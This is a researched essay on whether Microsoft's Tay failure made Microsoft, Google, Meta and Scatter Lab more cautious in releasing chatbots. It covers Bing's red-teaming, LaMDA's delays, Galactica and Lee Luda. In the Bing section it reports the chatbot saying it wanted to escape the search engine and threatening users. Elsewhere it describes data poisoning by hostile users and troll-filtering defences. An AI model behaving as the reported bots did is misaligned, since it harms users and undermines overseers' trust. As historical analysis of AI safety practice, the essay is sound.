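In November 2018 Microsoft published *Responsible bots*, ten guidelines for people who build chatbots. Lili Cheng, whose group had developed Tay, wrote the announcement but did not mention Tay in it. She credited lessons from building conversational software since 1995, when Microsoft made a graphical chat program called Comic Chat, and from more recent work on the assistant Cortana and on Zo.

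Press coverage added the connection to Tay. VentureBeat began its account of the guidelines with the events of March 2016 and called those events a turning point in Microsoft's approach to chatbots. It then quoted Cheng on how the lessons of "[our] experiences" had shaped the guidelines, but replaced the words naming Cortana and Zo with an ellipsis. After several paragraphs about Tay, readers would naturally have assumed that Cheng meant Tay.

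Still, the fact that Cheng did not mention Tay is only weak evidence that Tay did not matter. The announcement was for customers who might build bots with Microsoft's tools, and Microsoft had little reason to remind them of Tay's failure. Tay may also have had an influence through Zo, which Microsoft made cautious partly in response to Tay.

Some of the advice would have helped with Tay. Cheng told developers to prevent abuse and pointed them to Microsoft's software for detecting offensive text. Cheng also wrote that a bot that takes pizza orders should avoid race, gender, religion and politics. But the announcement focused mostly on bots that affect people's jobs, money or health, where a person might need to take over. Tay, a bot that told jokes in the persona of a teenager, did none of this. Cheng's stated reason for writing the guidelines was that customers kept asking for advice, which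 also fits a commercial explanation.

The guidelines were not binding, but they affected some work inside Microsoft. A year later, Microsoft's *Building responsible and trustworthy conversational AI* described how the marketing department had used them for a program that emailed potential customers. The team defined the program's tasks before building it, tracked how reliably it understood replies, and had it pass difficult ones to a person. These precautions are sensible, but they have little bearing on how to launch a chatbot on Twitter.

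### A committee, a set of principles and an office

Microsoft also created bodies to oversee its AI work in general. In 2017 it set up the Aether (AI, Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research) committee. In 2018 it adopted six principles: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency and accountability. In 2019 it opened an Office of Responsible AI. These dates come from Microsoft's *Seven things to know about Responsible AI* (2023), by Natasha Crampton, who runs the office. ITPro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?* dates the office to 2018.

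ITPro's article presents all of this as a response to Tay. It describes the failure as a wake-up call for a company that until then had few internal rules on developing AI, and Crampton's policies as safeguards against a repeat. The connection is the journalist's and may well be right, but Crampton never mentions Tay in the quoted passages. She says she wants to do for responsible AI "what we did for privacy or security", so her stated model is Microsoft's earlier reforms in those areas.

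A founding document that gave Tay as a reason for creating one of these bodies would be much stronger evidence, but Microsoft's public accounts of how they began do not include one. Crampton's 2023 history of the committee, the principles and the office does not mention Tay. In February 2023, a Microsoft spokesperson told Matsakis (2023, *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*) that "past learnings" had helped shape the company's approach, particularly the principles, but did not say which learnings.

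The strongest testimony comes from Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. In a podcast interview quoted by Fortune (2023), Scott called Tay "one of the catalyzing events" for the company's work on AI safety and ethics, and said Microsoft had to solve these problems to avoid similar mistakes. His account deserves some weight because he volunteered an old embarrassment. But he was speaking nearly seven years later, in the week Microsoft launched Bing's chatbot, when the company had strong reason to show that it had learned from Tay. He also described Tay as only one of the events that prompted the work. Fortune added that this work had prepared Microsoft to move quickly on its partnership with OpenAI, in which it invested $1 billion in 2019 and another $2 billion in 2021. If that is true, Tay helped Microsoft release a much more powerful chatbot sooner, which differs from what people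 usually mean when they say a failure made a company careful.

The office's work is better documented than Microsoft's reasons for creating it. Unlike Aether, which could only advise, the office could set policy and review projects. It looked for "sensitive" uses, such as ones that might infringe human rights, deny someone a loan, involve the public sector, or harm users physically, psychologically or materially. These criteria may not have caught Tay, because a reviewer would have had to foresee that an entertainment bot could do psychological harm, which the Tay team had failed to do. Most of the policies were still being piloted in 2020, four years after Tay.

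### Bing's chatbot

Microsoft launched a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, on 7 February 2023. It ran on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI had not yet released, and used web searches to answer questions. Like Tay, it was made to chat with the general public, so it is the best available test of whether Microsoft had changed how it released chatbots.

Microsoft prepared differently for Bing's chatbot than it had for Tay. In 2016 Lee had described stress tests meant to make conversations pleasant, whereas Bing's testers tried to make them go wrong. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), the company and OpenAI began trying to get harmful responses from the model in late summer 2022, before adding any safeguards. Other experts then attacked the chatbot itself over several rounds. Microsoft wrote in a later post about the team that does this work, founded in 2018, that the effort on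 Bing took dozens of people and hundreds of hours. They looked for faults that ordinary users might run into as well as ones that attackers might exploit.

Microsoft also tried to measure how often the chatbot produced harmful responses. Experts wrote templates for conversations likely to turn harmful, and a program used them to simulate a user. GPT-4 then labelled the transcripts, using instructions that staff had refined until its labels largely matched people's. This let Microsoft repeat the measurement whenever it changed the product.

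Microsoft also limited access through a waiting list and required people to sign in with a Microsoft account, which made it easier to act against abusers. Each reply drew on the user's own recent conversation, search results and Microsoft's instructions, so one person's abuse could not directly affect a stranger's chat, as it apparently could with Tay. Microsoft chose to use a waiting list, but the separation between users might have come with the technology, since developers train a large language model before release and don't need it to learn from each conversation as it happens.

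Despite all this, the chatbot soon alarmed people. It told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that its real name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it loved him (Mollman, 2023, *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*). Other users got threats and lists of ethnic slurs. Scott told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Lee had defended Tay's launch in much the same way in 2016.

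But Microsoft had already tested the chatbot outside the lab, starting in India in late 2020 with a chat feature called Sydney. On 23 November 2022, eleven weeks before the launch, a user named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney had become rude and had replied "You are irrelevant and doomed" to a threat to report it. Another user reported similar hostility in a trial from December to early January, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird*. The Microsoft representative on the forum did not seem to know what Sydney was. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of web services, at first said there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type", but later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

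Microsoft launched in another country first, which was in effect what Nadella had proposed in 2016. But either it didn't watch that trial closely enough, or the people watching had no way to reach the people deciding on the later launch. A trial in one country makes a later launch safer only if complaints from the trial can delay that launch.

In April 2026, a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz made a more serious charge, that Microsoft had released an early version of the model in India without completing a required safety review (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #16*). According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, the review belonged to a joint board of Microsoft and OpenAI, and OpenAI had advised against the test. Microsoft first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4 and later confirmed it. Gupta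 may not have been talking to that version, since Microsoft's spokesperson said in 2023 that the Indian trials used earlier models.

If the report is accurate, by 2022 Microsoft had the kind of safeguard it lacked in 2016, a review before launch that included people from outside the company, but went ahead without that review. OpenAI also warned Microsoft before the public launch not to rush GPT-4 into Bing, because reducing the inaccurate and strange answers might take time, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Siasat Daily's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*.

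Microsoft responded quickly to the disturbing conversations by limiting the length of Bing's chats, which had been unlimited at launch. On 17 February, ten days after the launch, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* announced a cap of five exchanges per session and 50 per day, on the grounds that very long sessions confused the model. Only about 1% of conversations had run to 50 or more messages, so the daily cap did not affect most users. The bot also began to decline questions about its feelings or about Sydney, much as Zo had declined to discuss politics. Over the following weeks Microsoft raised the session cap to 10 exchanges and then to 15, as Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* reported. This was a staged release in practice as well as in name, because Microsoft used what it saw among early users to restrict everyone and then loosened the restriction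 in steps.

### Which differences come from Tay?

The evidence that Microsoft changed a practice is often good where the evidence that Tay caused the change is poor.

| Difference from Tay's launch | Evidence that it happened | Evidence that Tay caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Zo refused whole subjects | Strong: several reporters tested it | Fairly strong: the refusals match Tay's worst output |
| Zo started on a messaging app | Strong | Weak: Tay was on Kik too, and Zo later reached Twitter |
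| Principles and an office to review AI projects | Strong | Moderate: Nadella and Scott credit Tay in general terms, but accounts of the founding don't |
| Testers tried to provoke harmful output from Bing | Good, but only from Microsoft | Moderate: it fills the gap Lee admitted, but OpenAI took part |
| Bing had a waiting list | Strong | Weak: OpenAI had already used one for GPT-3 |
| Microsoft capped Bing's chats and kept it online | Strong | None: the caps answered a new fault |

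The hostile testing of Bing is the hardest to judge. Microsoft may have done it because Tay showed that friendly testers miss things, but it might also have done it with any new and powerful model, especially alongside a partner that wanted the same tests. Microsoft's descriptions of the Bing tests do not mention Tay. If Tay had been the reason for them, Microsoft might have been glad to say so in 2023, when journalists were bringing up Tay anyway.

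Microsoft did not halt development after Tay, as it had done after Code Red. It announced a major chatbot strategy within days of Tay's failure and released a new chatbot to the public by December. Microsoft took years to build up its AI reviews, and over that time it was also selling more AI to companies that wanted reassurance, so causes other than Tay could well have prompted the reviews.

Microsoft became less cautious about keeping a chatbot running after a public failure. It withdrew Tay for good, but it kept Zo running after the remark about the Quran and Bing running after the threats. This was partly because Bing's faults were easier to contain, since its worst replies appeared in private chats and a cap on chat length reduced them. Microsoft also had more to lose by withdrawing Bing. Tay was an experiment it could do without, but at Bing's launch Nadella said that "a race starts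 today" with Google, as Stratechery's *New Bing, and an Interview with Kevin Scott and Sam Altman* recorded. Taking the chatbot offline would have meant dropping out of that race in its second week.

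## Did Tay make other companies hold back?

Google, Microsoft's opponent in that race, had built a comparable chatbot years earlier. A team there wanted to launch it, but executives repeatedly refused. That makes Google the best place to look for an effect of Tay outside Microsoft. Tay probably contributed to those refusals, but it was one worry among several, and the evidence for its influence is weaker than the press coverage of early 2023 implied.

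### From Meena to Bard

Around 2018, Daniel De Freitas, a YouTube engineer, started a side project at Google to build a chatbot that could hold a convincing conversation. The fullest account of what followed is *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a March 2023 Wall Street Journal report that Fox Business republished.

The chatbot, called Meena, stayed secret until January 2020, when Adiwardana and Luong (2020) described it in *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*. Google had trained it on 341 gigabytes of text from public social-media conversations. Crowd workers judged whether each of its replies made sense and was specific to what the other person had just said. Averaged over the two questions, Meena scored 79% and people scored 86%. Google was not releasing a demo, "given the challenges" of safety and bias, so nobody outside the company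 could check these results by talking to Meena. Adiwardana and Luong added that Google might share the trained model with researchers in the coming months.

Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the transformer, the design behind most later language models, joined the project, and the team renamed the chatbot LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications). According to the Journal's report, De Freitas and Shazeer pushed Google to let outside researchers use it. They also tried to get it into Google Assistant, a voice helper with more than 500 million monthly users, and later asked for a public demo. The Assistant team experimented with LaMDA's answers, but executives would not allow the demo. At least once, they said the program fell short of the company's standards for safety and fairness.

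In May 2021 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, presented LaMDA at the company's annual conference. He showed two prerecorded conversations in which LaMDA answered as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. De Freitas and Shazeer left later that year to found a chatbot company, Character.AI. Pichai had personally asked them to stay, but had not promised that LaMDA would ever be released to the public.

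Google first let consumers try a limited version in August 2022, through an app called AI Test Kitchen, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023). On 6 February 2023, Google announced Bard, which Fortune (2023) described as an experimental service powered by LaMDA. It opened Bard to the public in March.

The people who built the chatbot experienced the delay as a series of refusals, although the sequence of a research paper, a recorded demonstration, a restricted app and then a public service looks like a staged release from the outside. They did not describe a plan in which good test results would lead to the next step. Some of the delay did have a technical reason. Google Research's *LaMDA* (2022) called the company's attempt to develop a practical measure of safety "very early work", and a company that can't yet measure harm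 has good reason to keep its audience small.

### The testimony about Tay

The most direct testimony comes from Gaurav Nemade, LaMDA's first product manager, in an October 2023 podcast interview. According to Kantrowitz's summary in *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*, Nemade mainly attributed the delay in releasing LaMDA to worries about public relations and the "dark cloud" that Tay had cast.

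Nemade worked on the chatbot until 2020 and was close to the early decisions, but had left by the time Google turned down the later requests. The interview took place almost a year after ChatGPT's launch, on a programme about how Google had missed its chance, when it was easy to see the refusals as timid. A product manager whose product never shipped also has some reason to blame nervous leaders rather than the product. The remark about Tay is Kantrowitz's paraphrase, and the words he quotes from Nemade are about publicity in general: "PR always top of mind for leaders."

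That March, however, Nemade had told the Journal that Google's leaders rejected even a limited release because the chatbot did not meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness. Both accounts could be true if the leaders cited the principles officially but their underlying fear was bad publicity. But leaders who sincerely thought the chatbot was unsafe would have given the same reason, so we can't tell from the refusal which motive mattered more.

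The Journal devoted one sentence of its own reporting to Tay. It reported that while Meena was still secret, some Google employees worried about the risks of such programs after what had happened to Microsoft. This dates the worry to before the first refusals, which Nemade's later recollection does not do. But the Journal did not name the employees or report that any of them had a say in the decision. Its reporters attributed Google's caution to years of controversy over the company's own AI work.

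Other journalists made the link themselves. In 2020, MIT Technology Review's *Google says its new chatbot Meena is the best in the world* called Google's decision to withhold a demo "probably a good thing" and mentioned Tay in the next sentence. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that technology giants had been "skittish since public debacles like Microsoft's Tay". Its reporters had interviewed six current and former Google and Meta employees, so the statement may rest on what insiders told them, but they did not attribute it to anyone. Axios' *In AI arms race, ethics may be the first casualty* (2023) made the strongest claim, that missteps like Tay had made the giants reluctant to release their most advanced systems. Counting these articles as separate pieces of evidence would be a mistake, because the connection is an obvious one for a technology journalist to make, whether or not it ever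 came up in a meeting at Google.

Several other insiders have explained the delay without mentioning Tay. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that the company had invested too little in the technology and was "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things" (Brin (2025), in *Google Origins and AI Futures*, a talk at Stanford). This was a frank admission about his own company, but Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) notes that Brin had retired in 2019, so he may know about the refusals only second-hand. Mustafa Suleyman, who worked at Google during this period, recalled that about half the people there were "brutal skeptics" who thought LaMDA would keep making up facts, would never be safe and would undermine the search business. By the time he said this, he was running Microsoft's AI division, as ITPro's *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’* reports, and a story about Google's missed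 opportunity suits a competitor. Jack Krawczyk, who tested Meena for Google Assistant in 2020 and later led work on Bard, told First Round Review that the team was amazed by the technology but worried that it tended to make things up.

Their silence about Tay is only weak evidence against its influence. Brin's audience would have known that chatbots say dumb things without hearing an example, and many people knew it because of Tay. The worries themselves are more informative. Tay's best-known weakness was that a hostile crowd could get it to say vile things in public. Krawczyk and Suleyman share a worry about invented facts, which has little to do with that weakness, and the stated concern about safety and bias overlaps with it only partly. Nobody in these accounts recalls Google asking whether hostile users could do the same to Meena.

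### Google's own troubles

Google also had an embarrassment of its own before Tay. In 2015 its Photos service labelled pictures of a Black software developer and a friend as "gorillas". Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) reports that three years later the company still had not fixed the underlying technology and had instead removed results for searches such as "gorilla" and "monkey". If fear of racist output held Meena back, Photos is at least as plausible a source of that fear as a competitor's bot.

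In 2018 employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract under which Google's AI would help to identify possible drone targets. Google dropped the project and published a set of AI principles, including that its systems should be "built and tested for safety" and should avoid unfair bias. The Inquirer also attributes the principles to a backlash over Duplex, a system that Google had demonstrated phoning restaurants to book tables without disclosing that it was a machine. The principles were the stated reason for refusing to release Meena, so a public document connects that refusal with Maven and Duplex, but no such document connects it with Tay. A protest about drones does not explain why the principles covered unfair bias. Tay could have influenced that part, but Photos could have too.

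Two later disputes could have affected only the decisions that came after them. In December 2020, Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, left the company in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru says Google fired her. Google denies this and said the research was not rigorous enough. More than a dozen current and former employees told Bloomberg that the removal of Gebru and her co-leader, Margaret Mitchell, was a turning point. Their removal made language models a sensitive subject for Google. In May 2021, a week before Pichai demonstrated LaMDA, the company promised to double the size of its AI ethics group.

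In 2022 the engineer Blake Lemoine came to believe that LaMDA was sentient, and also said that it held discriminatory views about some races and religions (Fortune, 2022). Google put him on leave in June after he published his conversations with it, and later fired him. Lemoine told the Journal that Google had considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its May 2022 conference but decided against it once his conclusions caused controversy inside the company. He is not a neutral judge of how much his own claims mattered. They also can't have caused much concern at Google, since it opened AI Test Kitchen to consumers in August.

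Google's search business was a reason for caution throughout. Its parent company, Alphabet, reported nearly $283 billion in revenue for 2022, most of it from advertising on search results. A chatbot that gives one answer leaves less room for advertisements than a page of links, and Google might be liable if the answer was harmful or copied. The analyst Dexter Thillien pointed out in an article carried by Fortune (2023) that wrong answers also reflect badly on a search engine.

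| Possible cause | Date | Could explain the refusal to release Meena | Could explain the refusals of 2021–22 | Could explain the change of course after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Photos' racist label | 2015 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tay | 2016 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maven, Duplex and the AI principles | 2018 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dispute over Gebru's departure | December 2020 | No | Yes | No |
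| Lemoine's claims | 2022 | No | Only in 2022 | No |
| Protecting the search business | Throughout | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Protecting search is the only cause in the table that fits all three columns. Releasing a chatbot put the search business at risk while no competitor had a popular one, and once a competitor did, waiting also put it at risk. The other causes could still have contributed, since a large company can have several reasons for holding back. Tay might have made the risk to search seem more vivid by showing how quickly a chatbot could embarrass its owner.

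Two people who left Google in very different circumstances both said it had weighed risk against gain. Shazeer told a16z, a venture capital firm, that there was "just too much brand risk in large companies to ever launch anything fun". The Inquirer reported Gebru's view that Google lacked a strong enough business incentive to risk its reputation. Shazeer had a start-up, Character.AI, to promote and Gebru had a grievance, but their interests differed, which makes their agreement more persuasive. Shazeer thought the caution was excessive, which is harder to accept now that Character.AI has faced lawsuits over harm to its users, some of them minors. Futurism interviewed one mother whose son had killed himself.

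On this view, Tay could have affected Google by raising its estimate of how much a bad launch would hurt the company. Tay would not have helped Google estimate how much it might earn from a good launch, or how much it would lose by letting another company go first.

### How the caution gave way

In December 2022, soon after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Google employees asked at a company meeting whether Google had missed an opportunity, since it had already had LaMDA for a long time. According to Newsio (2022), Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI division, answered that the company was moving "more conservatively" than a small start-up because it faced far more "reputational risk". He said the models were not ready for a broad rollout, since they could tell a user that elephants lay the largest eggs of any animal. His answer is better evidence than the later recollections in one respect, because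 it dates from before Google changed course. But he was explaining to disappointed staff why a competitor had launched first, which gave him an obvious motive to call the delay responsible.

Bloomberg reports that in the same month, senior leaders declared a "code red" over the competition and became willing to take more risk. According to employees, the leaders decided that the public might forgive a product's shortcomings if Google called it an experiment. Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told the group responsible for upholding the AI principles that some compromises might be necessary. Google scored products' readiness for release in several categories. Gennai said child safety would still have to reach 100%, but for fairness, "we might be at 80, 85 percent, or something", and that could be enough for a launch. Fairness was one of Google's two reasons for refusing to release Meena.

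Google opened Bard to the public in March, despite employees' warnings and an embarrassing public error. One employee who tried it before its release called it "a pathological liar", and another reported that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash. In February an employee posted a plea not to launch it, which nearly 7,000 people viewed. Bard also made a factual error in Google's own promotional demonstration that month, after which the company lost $100 billion in market value, according to Fortune. Microsoft had lost nothing on that scale over Tay.

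Before it did so, members of Gennai's team had said in a risk evaluation that Bard was not ready and could cause harm. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Gennai overruled the evaluation. The New York Times, as summarised by Business Insider, reported that two reviewers had recommended blocking the release, and that Gennai altered their document to remove the recommendation and play down the risks. Gennai disputes this. She says she added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who decided that a limited experimental launch was appropriate.

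The two sides disagree about what Gennai did to the document. Either way, staff whose job was to assess the risks thought Bard was not ready, and Google launched it. Google's review had used the company's principles to stop the same line of chatbots three years earlier, when its leaders were inclined to wait. By the time of Bard they were in a hurry, and the review did not stop the launch.

Gradual improvement in the chatbot doesn't explain why Google announced Bard when it did, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch. Krawczyk said the technology had "been ready for quite a while", and he credited ChatGPT with showing people that there was excitement about the technology as well as risk. Improvement is still a possible defense of the decision. Google told the Journal that LaMDA had become safer and more accurate over the years, and some employees told Bloomberg that Bard was safer than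 its competitors. Google also kept some precautions. Krawczyk said it gave a panel of outside testers early access and had Bard refuse to say how much Tylenol to give a feverish child, because a made-up answer could be dangerous.

This suggests how Tay's influence could have been real and still have ended so suddenly. For years Tay was the most famous example of what happens when a large company lets the public talk to an unpredictable chatbot. Then ChatGPT made plenty of mistakes and people liked it anyway. An executive who had learned from Tay that the public punishes such launches could reasonably have changed their mind in December 2022. One who had learned that such systems harm people had much less reason to, since Bard's testers were still finding dangerous advice. Google acted more like the first executive. Its caution did not return, either. Search Engine Land's *Head of Google Search*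 reports that Liz Reid later told staff that Google would not hold back AI search features over "occasional problems".

Microsoft opened Bing's chatbot to the public before Google opened Bard, even though Tay had been Microsoft's own chatbot. If the memory of Tay had kept companies away from chatbots, Microsoft should have been the most reluctant. Microsoft had a small search business to protect and could take users from Google's much larger one. That difference predicts the order in which they released their chatbots, whatever each company remembered about Tay.

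### What 28 other organisations feared

Google is only one company, and an unusual one. Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organisations, and their study is the closest thing to a survey of Tay's effect elsewhere. Poisoning was the most feared attack, chosen by 10 organisations, followed by model theft, chosen by 6.

Siva Kumar and colleagues say only that Tay may be linked to this fear of poisoning, and the only respondent they quote naming Tay is a financial technology firm. As Microsoft employees, they would think of Tay more readily than most people, and they might remind a respondent of it without mentioning it. An organisation that had never heard of Tay could still fear poisoning, because any business that acts on a model's output suffers if someone corrupts the model.

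The numbers are also slightly unreliable. Each of the 28 organisations could choose only one attack, yet the choices in the published table add up to 29. The table of organisation types also adds up to 29, so Siva Kumar and colleagues may have counted one organisation twice. Without the extra choice, poisoning would still rank first, with at least 9.

However, the ranking only compares attacks on machine learning that the interviewers had listed, so it does not show that poisoning worried anyone very much. One security analyst told them that the organisation's main threats were fraudulent emails and malicious software, and that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic". Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues later surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) and also found that ordinary security threats seemed to be a larger concern.

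Four years after Tay, few of the organisations had protections against attacks on their systems, and only six, all large companies or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to the problem. We can't tell from the interviews whether Tay stopped any of them from launching a chatbot, because Siva Kumar and colleagues asked about attacks on systems the organisations already had. The researchers also left out start-ups, the kind of company De Freitas and Shazeer founded when Google would not release their chatbot.

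## Did Meta and Scatter Lab change after withdrawing their own systems?

That survey left out start-ups like Scatter Lab, the South Korean company behind the chatbot Lee Luda. Scatter Lab and Meta each had a public failure and released another system within two years, so we can compare what they did before and after. Scatter Lab changed where its chatbot's words came from and how it handled abuse, and there is good evidence that the failure was the reason. Meta restricted access to LLaMA, a language model it announced three months after Galactica, but it had already restricted a similar model six months before Galactica. Galactica's failure probably changed how Meta trained its later models more than it changed who could use them.

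### BlenderBot 3

Meta launched BlenderBot 3 on 5 August 2022 as a free demo of a chatbot that could search the internet. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes its safety checks. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, judged whether each user's message was safe, and judged the bot's reply before the user saw it. If the classifier or a separate keyword list flagged either one, the bot changed the subject. It also had prepared answers on self-harm and on medical subjects such as Covid. Only adults in the United States could use the demo. According to the company's announcement, Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022), they had to agree not to provoke offensive statements on purpose, though such a condition probably would not have stopped the people who attacked Tay.

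Shuster and colleagues cite Tay as an example of what hostile users can do to a chatbot that learns from the public. BlenderBot 3 avoided Tay's best-known weakness because it did not learn while it talked. Meta planned to retrain it later, in large batches, after filtering out what "trolls" had contributed. In a test where half the users were trolls, ordinary training left the model with an error rate of 31%. The best filter cut this to 12% by looking at each user's whole record as well as single messages. This is a more concrete sign of Tay's influence than anything from Google, but the paper cites Tay only in passing, and anyone who trains a chatbot on strangers' messages needs some such defence.

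The safeguards did not prevent embarrassing replies. Fortune reported that the bot gave conflicting opinions of Donald Trump and called Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, the world's greatest president. The journalist Jeff Horwitz posted a screenshot in which the bot apparently said that Jews were "overrepresented among America's super rich". A keyword list would not catch this stereotype because none of the words is offensive by itself, and the classifier evidently missed it too.

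On 8 August Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research, called the replies "painful" but defended the demo, arguing that researchers need public tests to build robust chatbots. Peter Lee had argued much the same after Tay. Meta was better placed than Microsoft because it had warned people at the launch that the bot might say such things, and it had data on users' complaints. Pineau said Meta had collected 70,000 conversations, and that users had flagged 0.11% of the bot's replies as inappropriate, 1.36% as nonsensical and 1% as off-topic.

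Pineau's figures covered 260,000 messages, so 0.11% is about 290 replies. That rate is close to the one in a thousand that Alex Lebrun of Facebook had estimated years earlier. But it measures complaints, and only a quarter of participants gave any feedback. Someone who enjoys a vile reply also has little reason to flag it. Meta's original announcement had put the rate of rude or inappropriate replies at 0.16%. The fall to 0.11% doesn't show that the bot had improved, since it wasn't learning from its conversations during those few days.

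Meta kept the demo online. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues describe BlenderBot 3x, which Meta trained on the demo's conversations to make it safer and more skilled. They also published more than six million lines of conversation, with identifying details removed, for other researchers to use. Meta had planned all this before the launch, so it was continuing its programme rather than changing course.

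### Galactica

In November 2022, three months after BlenderBot 3, Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientists. According to *Galactica* (2022), it was meant to organise scientific knowledge, and Meta trained it on a curated collection of scientific text instead of the unsorted web pages used for other models. The largest version scored 20.4% on a set of hard mathematics problems, against 8.8% for a Google model more than four times its size. Visitors to the public demo could ask for literature reviews, lecture notes and encyclopedia articles.

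Scientists who asked Galactica about their own fields were alarmed. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, wrote on Twitter that its answers had been wrong or biased every time but had sounded authoritative. Galactica made up papers and attributed some of them to real researchers, and users got it to write about the history of bears in space. It also returned nothing on subjects such as racism and AIDS, so Meta had apparently filtered the demo for offensive content, the problem earlier chatbots were known for. Meta had also chosen the training text carefully. That can remove a lot of abuse, but a model trained only on good papers can still make things up, as Galactica did.

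Meta opened the demo on 15 November and closed it on the 17th. The team thanked people for their feedback and said it had paused the demo. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, blamed users, writing on Twitter that people could no longer have fun by "casually misusing it" and asking, "Happy?"

Ross Taylor, the first author of the Galactica paper, gave a more self-critical account on the same site a year later. He said his team of eight had been overstretched and had released a base model without proper checks. A base model has learned to continue text but has had no further training in giving good answers. The team had put warnings about invented facts on Galactica's site and hoped to learn what scientists would ask, but Taylor admitted that they should have known better.

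People at Meta had learned from BlenderBot 3 what happens when the public uses a research demo, but that seems to have had little effect on Galactica. One reason may be that what they learned never reached the small, separate team that built it.

### LLaMA and the OPT-175B check

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023. It offered no public demo, and researchers had to apply for the weights, which Meta licensed only for non-commercial research. Meta said it wanted to prevent misuse. The previous November, it had let anyone download Galactica, and it seems to have added the application process because of what happened with that release.

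Meta had restricted access to a large language model before either failure, which counts against this explanation. In May 2022 it released OPT-175B, a model about the size of GPT-3, only to people who applied for access, though anyone could download the smaller versions. Meta treated BlenderBot 3, which it built from OPT-175B, in the same way. It advertised the chatbot as "publicly available", but gave the largest version only to approved researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories. When Meta announced LLaMA, it offered access to almost the same list of people in almost the same words, so it was probably reusing an existing policy.

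| Release | Date | Weights of the largest model | Meta's own public demo |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | May 2022 | By application | No |
| BlenderBot 3 | August 2022 | By application | Yes, for US adults |
| Galactica | November 2022 | Open | Yes, closed within three days |
| LLaMA | February 2023 | By application | No |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | Open, under a licence | No |

Galactica was the exception among Meta's releases up to February 2023. Meta may have gone back to requiring applications for access because Galactica had gone badly. Or Galactica's team may have departed from the usual policy, while LLaMA's team followed it. The order of the releases fits both explanations equally well.

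Meta restricted LLaMA more than OPT in one respect, requiring people to apply even for the smallest version. Its earlier policy for OPT can't explain this change, but the withdrawal of Galactica might. Another possible explanation is that LLaMA's small models were much more capable than OPT's. The second smallest outperformed GPT-3 on most tests at less than a tenth of its size, so a company worried about misuse could no longer assume that small models were harmless.

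Restricting the weights would also have been an odd remedy for Galactica's failure. People complained about what the demo told the public, and the complaints largely died down when Meta closed it, even though anyone could still download the model. If Meta had been responding to that failure, we would expect it to avoid demos or train later models to answer more reliably. LLaMA had no demo, but neither did OPT-175B, which Meta released before Galactica. LLaMA was also another base model, without further training to make its answers more reliable.

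The restriction failed about a week after the announcement, when someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan and copies spread across the internet. In June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, with questions about the leak. Meta's next release was more open. From 18 July 2023 anyone who accepted the licence could download Llama 2 and use it commercially, though the very largest companies needed Meta's permission. A leak can lead a company to guard its next model better or to conclude that guarding it is pointless.

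Meta did prepare Llama 2 more thoroughly. It trained the chat versions further on people's ratings of their answers, and it reported that more than 350 people had red-teamed them, including specialists in cybersecurity and election fraud. Taylor's post has the clearest statement linking this release to an earlier failure. He wrote that most of Galactica's lessons and work went into Llama 2, and that his team did the research on learning from human feedback reported in the Llama 2 paper.

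Taylor obviously wanted to show that something good had come of Galactica, but most of Galactica's authors also appear on the Llama 2 paper, which supports his account. Llama 2's training also gave it what Taylor said the Galactica demo had lacked. Still, some of his "lessons" may have been technical ones that the team would have carried over even if the demo had succeeded. By July 2023 ChatGPT had also made this kind of training an obvious choice for any company that wanted people to use its chatbot.

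### How Scatter Lab built Lee Luda

Before releasing Lee Luda (Iruda in some translations), Scatter Lab ran two apps, Text At and Science of Love. Science of Love analysed people's conversations on KakaoTalk, a popular Korean messaging app, to estimate how much affection there was between them. Scatter Lab trained Luda on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users of the two apps, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*. Luda, whose persona was a 20-year-old student, replied by picking a message from a database of about 100 million private messages written by women in their twenties.

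Scatter Lab launched Luda on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020, and more than 750,000 people used it within a month. Buaeri reported in *AI 'Iruda' Service Temporarily Suspended* that Luda had called lesbians "disgusting" and said Black people looked "creepy". Some users shared sexual conversations they had had with Luda, and users of Science of Love discovered what had happened to their messages. Scatter Lab announced on 11 January 2021 that it was suspending the service.

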